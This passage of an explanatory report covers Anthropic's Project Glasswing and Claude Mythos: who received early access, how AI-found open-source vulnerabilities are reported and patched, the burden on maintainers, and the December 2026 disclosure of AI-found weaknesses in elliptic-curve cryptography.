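All eleven launch partners are based in the United States, and most are among the largest companies in their fields. According to The Next Web, critics' main complaint was that 40 to 50 organizations could see what Mythos finds before the rest of the world's businesses. The looser rules on sharing helped only in part, because an outsider could now hear about a flaw that a partner had found but still could not use the model to search its own code.

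Giving early access to the makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services was justified because their software is used worldwide. A hospital in Kenya gets the same Windows patch as one in Ohio. Giving their places to smaller or foreign firms for the sake of balance would have protected fewer people.

Early access is harder to justify for partners that mainly use software or sell protection. JPMorganChase had the model in April, while UK banks received a briefing in May. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that were not selected, and having the best tool a few months before those firms could win them customers. Including such companies is defensible, since a big bank's failure would hurt many people and security firms protect thousands of clients. But early access also gives them a commercial advantage, so the developer should be able to explain why it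 chose one firm and not its competitor.

The June expansion made the program less American but not global. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, named fourteen countries friendly to the United States, including Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. None of the fourteen is in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted the US and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, so the choice of countries was partly deliberate. The company declined to name the new members, which may protect them from thieves seeking access to the model but also prevents outsiders from checking whether they meet the test of 100 million people.

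The October rules opened the program to much smaller applicants. An independent researcher or volunteer maintainer can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year and has two certified testers and evidence of recent work. The early members kept an advantage because they moved into Specialized Access as a group, while Anthropic tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them for that tier.

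Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run this work. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, which would address the charge of favoritism better than any selection by a company that also sells to its partners. For now, Anthropic makes the decisions, jointly with the US government for the top tier.

### The charge of marketing

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move." In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that the company was asking for trust while withholding the details.

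The programmer Simon Willison responded on launch day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but expected that the caution was justified this time. He also checked Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD by locating the March patch and confirming that the code around it was that old.

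That check shows the flaw was real, but not that only Mythos could have found it. Willison also quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux maintainer, who had noticed AI-written flaw reports change from junk to real findings about a month earlier. Other models were evidently getting good at finding flaws too. Schneier has a point about finding flaws, but his objection doesn't address the jump in exploit writing that Epoch AI later confirmed, and that jump makes an unrestricted release dangerous.

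The commercial evidence about Anthropic's motive is mixed. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model, which a company interested only in publicity might not have done. But in those two months, some of the world's largest companies learned to depend on the model and had a price list for when their credits ran out. A restriction can serve both marketing and security, so the motive matters less than whether defenders became safer. On October 8, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that the program had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

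## Reporting and fixing the flaws the model finds

Glasswing partners can repair flaws in their own products, but when Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's open-source program, it has to report it and wait for the maintainers to patch it. Anthropic has used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. In May, Anthropic wrote that the slow part of securing software used to be finding flaws, and was now checking, reporting and patching them. By November, its models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source code, and maintainers had patched 629.

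### From candidate to patch

Anthropic calls each possible flaw a candidate until someone has checked it. It normally passes candidates to one of six outside security firms, giving priority to the flaws that look most serious. The firm tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the software's maintainer. The maintainer then writes and releases a patch, and can also publish an advisory, a public notice about the flaw. After an agreed wait, Anthropic publishes the details.

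One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so a fake bank site would look genuine. The flaw has since been patched and published as CVE-2026-5194.

Anthropic (2026) keeps the totals on a public dashboard. The table compares the dashboard's November figures with the May figures reported in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

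| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

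The numbers don't shrink at every step because findings reach maintainers in two ways. Some go through outside firms that check them first, and Anthropic sends others directly, often because the maintainer has asked for them. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, almost twice as many as had come through the firms, so at least 1,773 of the acknowledged reports must not have been checked by an outside firm.

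Reporting also lags far behind confirmation. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Somebody else had already reported some of the rest, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are still waiting for lack of capacity to report them. Hiring more people to check candidates would not fix this on its own.

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent. But Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week while only 23 a week were patched, so the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled to almost 4,500. The share of reports that maintainers acknowledged fell from 91 to 71 percent. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) links the acknowledgment count to the growing number of reports that maintainers receive from all sources.

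Some of the extra work was Anthropic's fault. In November it lowered its count of reported findings after discovering that many duplicated its other findings, which means some maintainers had been sent the same bug more than once.

### A public record of secret findings

Publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic instead publishes a ledger of hashes so that outsiders can check its claims about what it found and when. A hash is a string of letters and digits that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, there is no publicly known practical way to work backward from the hash to the file, or to make a second file with the same hash.

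For each finding, Anthropic prepares a file with the project's name, the flaw's location, a description and the steps to reproduce it. It hashes the file with SHA-3-512, a standard method, and adds the hash to the ledger. One entry from October 31, which begins with 0148f65dd05a, shows that both Claude and an outside firm rated the flaw as high severity, but it doesn't show which program the flaw is in.

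Once the waiting period ends, Anthropic can publish the file, and anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the one on the ledger. If the hashes match, Anthropic had that exact file when it published the hash. Cryptographers call this a commitment. An attacker could test guesses against the hash, but would have to guess the whole file exactly.

The commitment does not prove the date on a ledger entry. Anthropic takes that date from its own records, and it can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or published the hash. Garrity also found that Anthropic did not update the ledger for about three months after launching it in May. Anyone who wants independent proof that Anthropic had a finding by a certain date therefore needs a copy of the ledger saved by then.

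A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and a date. By November it had withdrawn 419 findings, and outsiders can't examine the ones it never revealed to learn what went wrong.

### Thirty days instead of ninety

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made on January 1, 2027. If a patch comes out sooner, Anthropic can announce the flaw then, but it will normally wait another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. Under the old policy that wait was 45 days.

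Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw on January 4, 2027. If the maintainer has not replied by January 19, Anthropic will try to involve an outside coordinator. On February 3 it will publish the flaw even if there is no patch, though a maintainer who is making progress can ask for an extension to February 17. If the maintainer releases a patch on January 20, Anthropic will publish the full details around February 19. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target is 7 days, which may be extended by another 7.

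Severity affects the deadline, and Claude tends to rate flaws as more severe than maintainers do. According to Garrity, among published findings that both had rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two categories and maintainers put 51.3 percent there. The outside firms' ratings were much closer to Claude's and were identical 88 percent of the time. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when ratings differ, so many flaws that Claude rates as serious will probably get a 45-day deadline.

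The deadlines are getting shorter because other people are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. By September, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* had counted 18 published findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, when the ledger listed 202 as fixed. It also describes a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the security firm AISLE had found and helped fix well before Anthropic's report. This kind of count will miss most of the dangerous cases, because an attacker who finds the same flaw has no reason to tell anyone.

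Maintainers need time to write patches that work, and thirty days may not always be enough. In May, Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. But that average covered only the 75 of 530 such bugs that maintainers had patched by then, and left out the slower ones that were still open.

The number of reports that arrive at once also matters. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. Some were now getting hundreds at once, and he gave two to eight hours as an example of how long one report can take a maintainer. At that rate, a hundred reports would take one person 5 to 20 weeks of full-time work, and many maintainers only work on their projects in the evenings.

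Anthropic therefore tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports. This is considerate to maintainers, but attackers may find the unreported flaws in the meantime. The deadline for fixing a flaw starts only when Anthropic reports it, so if a maintainer can handle five flaws a month, the rest wait with no deadline. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidates at its pace so far. Many candidates will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates, but there are now far more candidates than there were in June.

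The shorter deadlines will probably help most at projects that have enough staff but have been giving security fixes a low priority. Volunteers with long queues can't work faster because a deadline is closer, so the main effect on their projects may be that more flaws become public without a patch. Much also depends on whether Anthropic keeps to its own schedule. In June, Garrity identified ten findings that were past the 90-day limit but still hidden in the ledger.

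### VulnCheck's criticism

The harshest review of the program's results, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), came from VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works. VulnCheck compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure." The company is right that fixes have fallen far behind discoveries, but several of its comparisons make the program look worse than it is.

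The figure of 217 counts ledger entries with the status "fixed." As KIberblick pointed out, the dashboard counts 629 patches, including those from maintainers who never replied to the report. The wait between a patch and publication probably explains some of the difference. But the dashboard already showed 421 patches on September 8, and the usual 45-day wait had ended for all of them by November 2. About 200 patches that should apparently be in the ledger by now are therefore missing.

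The higher number is still probably more accurate. VulnCheck's own search of CVE records, GitHub advisories and Linux code changes found 442 CVEs that it could attribute to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The same problem affects VulnCheck's claim that only 15 more flaws were fixed between September and November, when the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208.

The comparison with 37,966 is also unfair to maintainers, because Anthropic had not yet told them about 87 percent of the candidates. They had patched about one in eight of the flaws they knew about. That share is low, but it is more than 20 times the 0.6 percent that VulnCheck's figures imply.

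VulnCheck also misread the roughly 1,650 duplicates it counted on the ledger. Anthropic lists a finding as a duplicate when it has found the same bug twice itself, and as withdrawn when the finding repeats an issue that was already known. VulnCheck took the duplicates as confirmation of its earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic waited. The duplicates are evidence of careless reporting, and they waste maintainers' time, but they can't be used to measure how often others find the same flaws.

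The 442 CVEs make up about 0.5 percent of all those published in 2026, which VulnCheck considers very little for such a prominent program. That share excludes bugs that maintainers fixed without requesting a CVE and most of the flaws that Glasswing partners quietly patch in their own products.

VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws. One was in Ghost, a program for running blogs and newsletters, and let anyone read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck suggests that the rest may not be very useful to attackers. But attacks would also be rare if maintainers had fixed the flaws in time, so the low number doesn't show whether the flaws were dangerous.

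The criticism of Anthropic's accuracy is stronger. Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real, but the firms have reviewed only 17 percent of the candidates. The 94.2 percent can also include flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

Curl's results show how much these definitions matter. VulnCheck reports that curl rejected 19 of 34 published findings from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends unreviewed findings to maintainers. Curl confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess the other nine. These figures come from a LinkedIn post by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, which KIberblick could not view.

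Other maintainers have had better results. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, who found that 72 of 74 reports from Anthropic were valid. Only five became CVEs. A report can describe a genuine bug that the maintainer doesn't consider a vulnerability. For example, curl's maintainers usually don't treat a bug as a security problem if it only lets a malicious server crash the program, since the server could cause similar trouble by stalling.

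The published reports may also make the scanner look worse than it is, because curl keeps reports of serious flaws private until a fix is ready. Cornelißen quotes Stenberg describing one of the scanner's findings as among "the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years." If checking reports did not take so long, a maintainer could reasonably accept many useless ones to get one like that.

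VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and promotes its products in the same series of posts. KIberblick, which pointed this out, runs a small flaw-finding service that checks every finding before reporting it. Anthropic benefits from large totals. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but they help explain why VulnCheck chose 217 and Anthropic emphasizes the thousands of flaws it has reported.

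### Maintainers take a break

For years, maintainers' main complaint about AI-generated reports was that most of them were junk. Stenberg (2026) wrote in May that curl was now getting a flood of high-quality reports because security researchers had learned to use AI well. This is better for security but can be more tiring for maintainers, because they can often reject a bad report quickly but must investigate a good one carefully and then patch the flaw. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many widely used JavaScript projects, said that "volunteer availability does not scale with report volume."

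Curl had already stopped paying rewards for bug reports. In June, *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3. According to The Stack's *curl takes security reports summer holiday*, curl has at least 20 billion installations, and customers who paid for support could still get help during the pause.

*What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the maintainers' immediate relief during the break, when they finally had time for new features and neglected parts of the code. Nobody had to issue an emergency CVE. No company bought a support contract to cover the gap, which Stenberg took as a sign that commercial users were not worried. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but thought it unlikely. One quiet month at a heavily audited project is encouraging, but it doesn't show that other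 projects could safely take a similar break.

A break of this length would conflict with Anthropic's new deadlines. If curl repeated it on the same dates in 2027, a serious flaw that Anthropic reported on July 1 would be due for publication on July 31, three days before curl started accepting reports again. Anthropic allows itself to adjust deadlines in unusual circumstances, and a planned holiday seems a good reason to.

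The OpenJS Foundation, which can issue CVE identifiers as a CVE Numbering Authority, followed curl's example and paused this work from September 17 to October 6. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, reports that volunteers watched for emergencies but none came. The foundation still published 34 CVEs that September, more than in any earlier month, even though the pause began halfway through the month. By late October it had published 146 for the year, compared with three in all of 2025.

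Critical flaws in the programming language PHP, the JavaScript platform Node.js and the code-hosting software GitLab came to light in the week of October 20, fortunately about two weeks after the pause ended. The OpenJS Foundation (2026) has announced another pause from December 18 to January 4 and now treats planned breaks as a normal part of security work. That seems wise, since a maintainer who quits leaves a much longer gap than a planned break does.

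### Fewer reports, better reports and more help

Anthropic's main response to its backlog was OSS Scanner, launched on October 8. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Projects that sign up get free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models, and the findings go to the maintainers without human review. A finding has no publication deadline unless someone at Anthropic or one of its firms later confirms the flaw. The maintainer then has 90 days under the policy in force at launch.

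The model's vulnerability reports seem to be good. In a test described in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), professional testers checked 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version. They judged 85 good enough for a normal report, 11 real but duplicates, and one wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation found the unreviewed reports as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He especially liked reports with a working exploit, which engineers can verify right away. The test did not cover less serious findings, and the testers were working for Anthropic.

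Cornelißen objects that the scanner passes the work of checking to volunteers and mostly helps the projects that need it least. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* confirms that it is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A library that two people maintain in their spare time still has to wait for a human reviewer. The objection is fair about who can join, but small projects could also benefit, because if OpenSSL and curl check their own findings, the outside firms have more time for everyone else. This depends on Anthropic continuing to pay for as much review as before.

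Cornelißen also worries that, without a deadline, a serious flaw can get lost among unread reports and nobody will follow up. Anthropic could reduce this risk by having people review the most severe findings left unanswered for a few weeks.

GitHub and Microsoft have tried sending fewer reports, in a pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). A maintainer can realistically read the roughly 16 reports this leaves per project. But at two to eight hours each, 16 reports still take 32 to 128 hours, so a good patch may help the maintainer more than another round of checking. Anthropic already suggests patches where it can, but maintainers have to review these too, and the scanner's terms state that a suggested patch may be incomplete or break something.

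Many findings are rejected because the scanner ran without the project's definition of a vulnerability. When Nesbitt (2026) ran two AI scanners on curl in May, most of the results didn't count as vulnerabilities under curl's published rules. Nesbitt has since built Scrutineer, a tool to keep such findings from reaching maintainers. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes writing a threat model for each project, which lists the inputs the program trusts and the problems that are out of scope. Staff check the threat model before any scan begins. Scans with one cost about a fifth less because the AI model did less work on irrelevant parts of the program. OSS Scanner also lets maintainers provide this kind of guidance.

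Curl has also saved time by asking people, since October 26, to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help fix them. This avoids the work of coordinating an embargo, and secrecy offers little protection for a minor flaw that others would soon find anyway. But if someone files a serious flaw as minor, attackers could see it before there is a patch. The OpenJS Foundation (2026) is using Node.js to study which flaws developers can safely fix in the open, with funding from the Sovereign Tech Agency.

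These measures save maintainers time, but they don't add people. Companies, by contrast, have paid engineers to fix their own code. In three weeks last spring, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of Anthropic's findings by then. The OpenJS Foundation has started an industry-funded program to pay for CVE coordination and support maintainers. According to Alpha-Omega, the foundation is also funding a dedicated AI security engineer for the Node.js ecosystem, which includes millions of packages. The job went to Ulises Gascón, who was already doing most of the work.

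## What to tell the public while details are withheld

Private reports and early access reach software makers, government agencies and a few hundred chosen organizations, but not most defenders. A town council or a factory with a fifteen-year-old control system will hear about a new danger only through a public warning, which attackers can also read. A more exact warning helps defenders respond better but also leaves attackers with less searching to do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government faced this trade-off in December 2026, after AI models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects internet traffic.

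### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The most familiar kind comes from detailed data, such as the blueprint of a weapon. A public warning that omits such details can still be hazardous in two other ways.

One risk of a public warning is that it draws attention to an idea. Bostrom called this an attention hazard, and it exists even when the idea is already known. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and learning which ones worry experts makes the search much shorter. If a country talks mostly about defending itself against viruses, for example, its enemies may conclude that viral weapons are worth investigating.

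A warning can also reveal that something is possible. Bostrom classed this as an idea hazard, meaning a general idea that is dangerous even without details. After the first nuclear explosion, every government knew a bomb could work, so its scientists no longer risked spending years on a dead end.

Saying nothing can also be risky. Bostrom noted that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. A developer therefore has to judge, for each detail, whether disclosing it would change what defenders do more than what attackers do.

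### From the discovery to the joint statement

Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. The two main types are RSA, which fails if someone can factor very large numbers quickly, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which depends on a different hard problem. A large quantum computer could solve both problems. Post-quantum cryptography uses newer methods based on problems that, as far as anyone knows, even a quantum computer could not solve quickly. The US agency NIST has published standards for it, and many organizations had begun switching before the AI findings.

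AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. Both companies told the US government. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that both companies and Google then paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reports that the agency has disputed such accounts.

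On November 30, The Information reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet." int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the list of areas to avoid, which included the problems behind RSA, elliptic curves and the post-quantum standards. A rival could learn from the story that OpenAI expected its models to make progress on such problems.

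On the same day, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. This was a separate result with no practical effect on systems in use, but its timing caused a lot of confusion.

The US government issued two warnings on December 2. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat." In a separate press release, the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the release as describing "a significant threat to cryptographic systems." The two texts are compatible, since the press release was for the most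 sensitive networks and counted future quantum computers as part of the threat. But people who read only one would have had very different ideas of the danger depending on which they read.

Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, backed the call to switch. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had been briefed and told people to assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) notes that Prince then walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack found "not very clear."

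Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the clearest official account the next day. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use, and was separate from the lattice paper. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

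On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement, after consulting the government about what to disclose and when. They told the public that:

- researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models;
- the weaknesses were in the mathematics, had always existed, and were not an immediate threat to the public;
- NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, and the findings had nothing to do with the lattice papers;
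- both companies would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, with critical systems finishing sooner.

They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and gave no estimate of what an attack would cost. Press reports soon supplied some of the missing details. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) cites the New York Times as reporting that the weakness is in one version of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer.

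### What defenders could act on

Organizations could start acting on the warnings without knowing which algorithm was weak. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) summarizes the NSA's instructions, which were to list every place that uses public-key algorithms, find the equipment that nobody can update, and move web services to the newest version of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Whitehouse said that people with reputable services and automatic updates would get the new protection without doing anything, and that it already covered about 70 percent of UK internet traffic.

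The eight companies were also a good choice of early supporters because they make browsers and phones and run much of the cloud. They can change both ends of a very large number of connections. Google and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, sped up their own plans after the announcement.

The missing details mattered more to organizations that could not switch quickly and needed a stopgap. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance included 3,072-bit RSA as one. Prince's first advice was to assume that RSA was affected. A company that believed him had no stopgap and could have moved to a 256-bit elliptic curve, possibly the weakest choice available.

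### What the vagueness cost

The worst confusion was about the replacement standards. Otto's article connected the NSA's warning to Anthropic's lattice paper, which had made the company "somewhat less confident" in the post-quantum standards over the long run. Readers could reasonably have concluded that the new standards were unreliable and that they should wait before switching, which was the opposite of what the NSA wanted. The NCSC corrected this within a day, but Anthropic and OpenAI took three days. One sentence about the new standards in the first announcement would have prevented the mistake without helping attackers.

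NIST owns the civilian standards and might have been expected to settle such questions. Late on December 3, it posted a short statement expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards, based on the research Anthropic had reported (NIST, 2026). Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement appears to cover only the published lattice work, and that NIST did not link to it from its home page.

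Outsiders could not judge the severity either. Soghoian relays that Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was "broken," a word cryptographers use differently from most people. The best publicly known attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps, which would take a hypothetical machine doing a billion billion steps a second around 11 trillion years. A new attack would take the same machine about 40,000 years if it needed 2^100 steps, or two weeks if it needed 2^80. Cryptographers could call the curve broken in either case, but only the two-week attack would be an emergency.

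Some defenders will respond to that uncertainty by rushing. Soghoian warns that a hurried switch can take important systems offline, and compares the danger to that of doing the Y2K upgrades without the years of planning and testing. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

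Markets also reacted. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reports that bitcoin fell almost 14 percent on December 3 before recovering to about $54,000. Two days later it was below $41,000, about half its November 4 level, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). By these figures, it had already lost more than a quarter of its value before the fall on December 3, so the warning can't account for the whole decline. The reaction may not have been panic, because Bitcoin's signatures depend on a 256-bit elliptic curve and investors had good reason to worry if such curves were weak.

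Withholding the algorithm's name also did little to keep it secret. On the day of the NSA's advisory, Valsorda (2026) inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, based on the algorithms the advisory listed. Hurst (2026) was less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the NSA's earlier guidance had also included the larger curve and RSA keys that it still allowed. The New York Times report is closer to Valsorda's reading. By December 8, attackers therefore had a plausible target, but cautious network operators still had no official confirmation of which systems to fix first.

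### Why nobody can patch a mathematical weakness

In 2025 the React team fixed a flaw by correcting a mistake in one program, and the new version did the same job as the old one. But a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics affects every program that uses it, even if the program's code has no mistakes, and the only complete fix is to replace the algorithm.

That takes much longer, because both ends of a connection, such as a browser and a server, must support post-quantum cryptography before they can use it. The certificates that authenticate websites need new signatures, and the organizations that issue them need new keys. Some equipment has the old algorithm built into its chips, and the NSA warned that buying more of it now could lead to costly hardware replacement. Bitcoin also has no single owner who can order an upgrade. The bank Standard Chartered halved its 2027 Bitcoin price forecast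 to $100,000, partly out of concern that decentralized governance would slow the change.

A replacement also can't protect data that an attacker has already copied. Suppose a hospital sent patient records in 2025 using a key that the new attack can recover. Anyone who stored that traffic can read the records once they have the attack, even if the hospital switches in 2027. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. Signatures are less urgent in this respect, since a forged signature is useful only while someone still accepts the old method, but Valsorda thinks they should be replaced now too.

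The agencies could tell everyone to switch to post-quantum cryptography while keeping the cause of the warning secret. Quantum computers had already given companies a reason to switch, so attackers would learn nothing from seeing them do it. In that respect, the warning was easier to write than one about a software bug, where the patch can lead attackers to the bug it fixes.

It is hard to keep the details secret for long enough. The UK's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, and the NCSC did not change it after the discovery. If the New York Times has the dates right, a second company reached much the same result about a month after the first. A four-year embargo is therefore unrealistic, and secrecy can only give extra time to the defenders who move fastest.

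### The case for publishing more

Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many people have tried in public to break it and failed. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke SIKE, a candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. If they hadn't published it, the world might have adopted SIKE. Anthropic and OpenAI appealed to the same tradition when they wrote in their joint statement that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them," but outsiders can't examine the attempts that succeeded.

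Open publication would let other experts check whether the companies are right that there is no immediate threat, and find out whether the attack extends to larger curves or to specialized signature schemes built on elliptic curves. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Given its intelligence work, the agency isn't an ideal judge of how much to publish.

Secrecy may also fail to stop adversaries. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the research pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

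Publishing an attack does far less harm before people depend on the algorithm. SIKE protected almost nothing when an attack on it was published in 2022. Elliptic curves protect a large part of the web, so attackers could use a published method immediately, while defenders would need years to respond. Keeping the method secret for even six months would let companies such as Google and Cloudflare move a great deal of traffic to other algorithms. Defenders who have to install new software would do the same thing whether or not they knew the method.

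This reply justifies withholding the method, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the algorithm's name. Officially naming the algorithm would have created a real attention hazard by removing some doubt for rival researchers deciding where to use their computing power. But once Valsorda's reading was circulating, the added risk was small, and the name would have helped defenders choose a stopgap and decide what to replace first. Naming the affected algorithms on December 5 would probably have been better.

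Before publishing its lattice paper, Anthropic showed the results to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers, which could then tell the public that the work was interesting but did not threaten cryptography in use. Soghoian wants cryptographers to be similarly briefed on the secret findings and free to talk, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

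An independent group could confirm the severity and the affected systems without publishing the attack, and the companies could post a hash of their proof to show later that they had it. A handful of cryptographers used to keeping embargoes would add some risk of a leak, but little compared with the risk from the staff of several companies and two governments.

OpenAI's Sam Altman would leave such choices to the government, which he said on a podcast was right to treat "who sees what when" as its decision. That position is reasonable for the method, given the stakes for national security, but harder to defend for a severity estimate that hospitals and banks in every country need.

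### How the Mythos announcement differed

Anthropic could be much more open in April when it announced Mythos Preview. It reported thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. This sounded more alarming than the December statements but told attackers less about where to search. People already assumed that such large programs had undiscovered flaws. By contrast, only a few public-key algorithms are in wide use, so naming one rules out most of the alternatives.

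Anthropic also had examples it could show safely. The OpenBSD flaw that Willison traced, which let anyone crash a server by sending it a couple of pieces of data, already had a patch. For its main comparison of exploit writing, Anthropic used Firefox flaws that Mozilla had fixed in the next version. These examples gave outsiders some evidence of the model's ability while adding little danger for users who had installed the updates.

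No patched example exists for a weakness in a widely used algorithm. The closest equivalent was the lattice paper, which showed publicly that Anthropic's models could do serious cryptographic research. If Anthropic and the agencies had explained from the start that the paper was separate from the secret findings, it could have made the warning more believable instead of more confusing.

### What a usable warning contains

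A developer can keep the method secret and still tell defenders how severe the problem is. The most useful measure of severity is who could carry out the attack now and roughly how much it would cost them. Whitehouse came closest to providing this in December, when he said that exploiting the weakness would remain "the domain of national security." That description is much more useful to a bank's planning than "significant threat."

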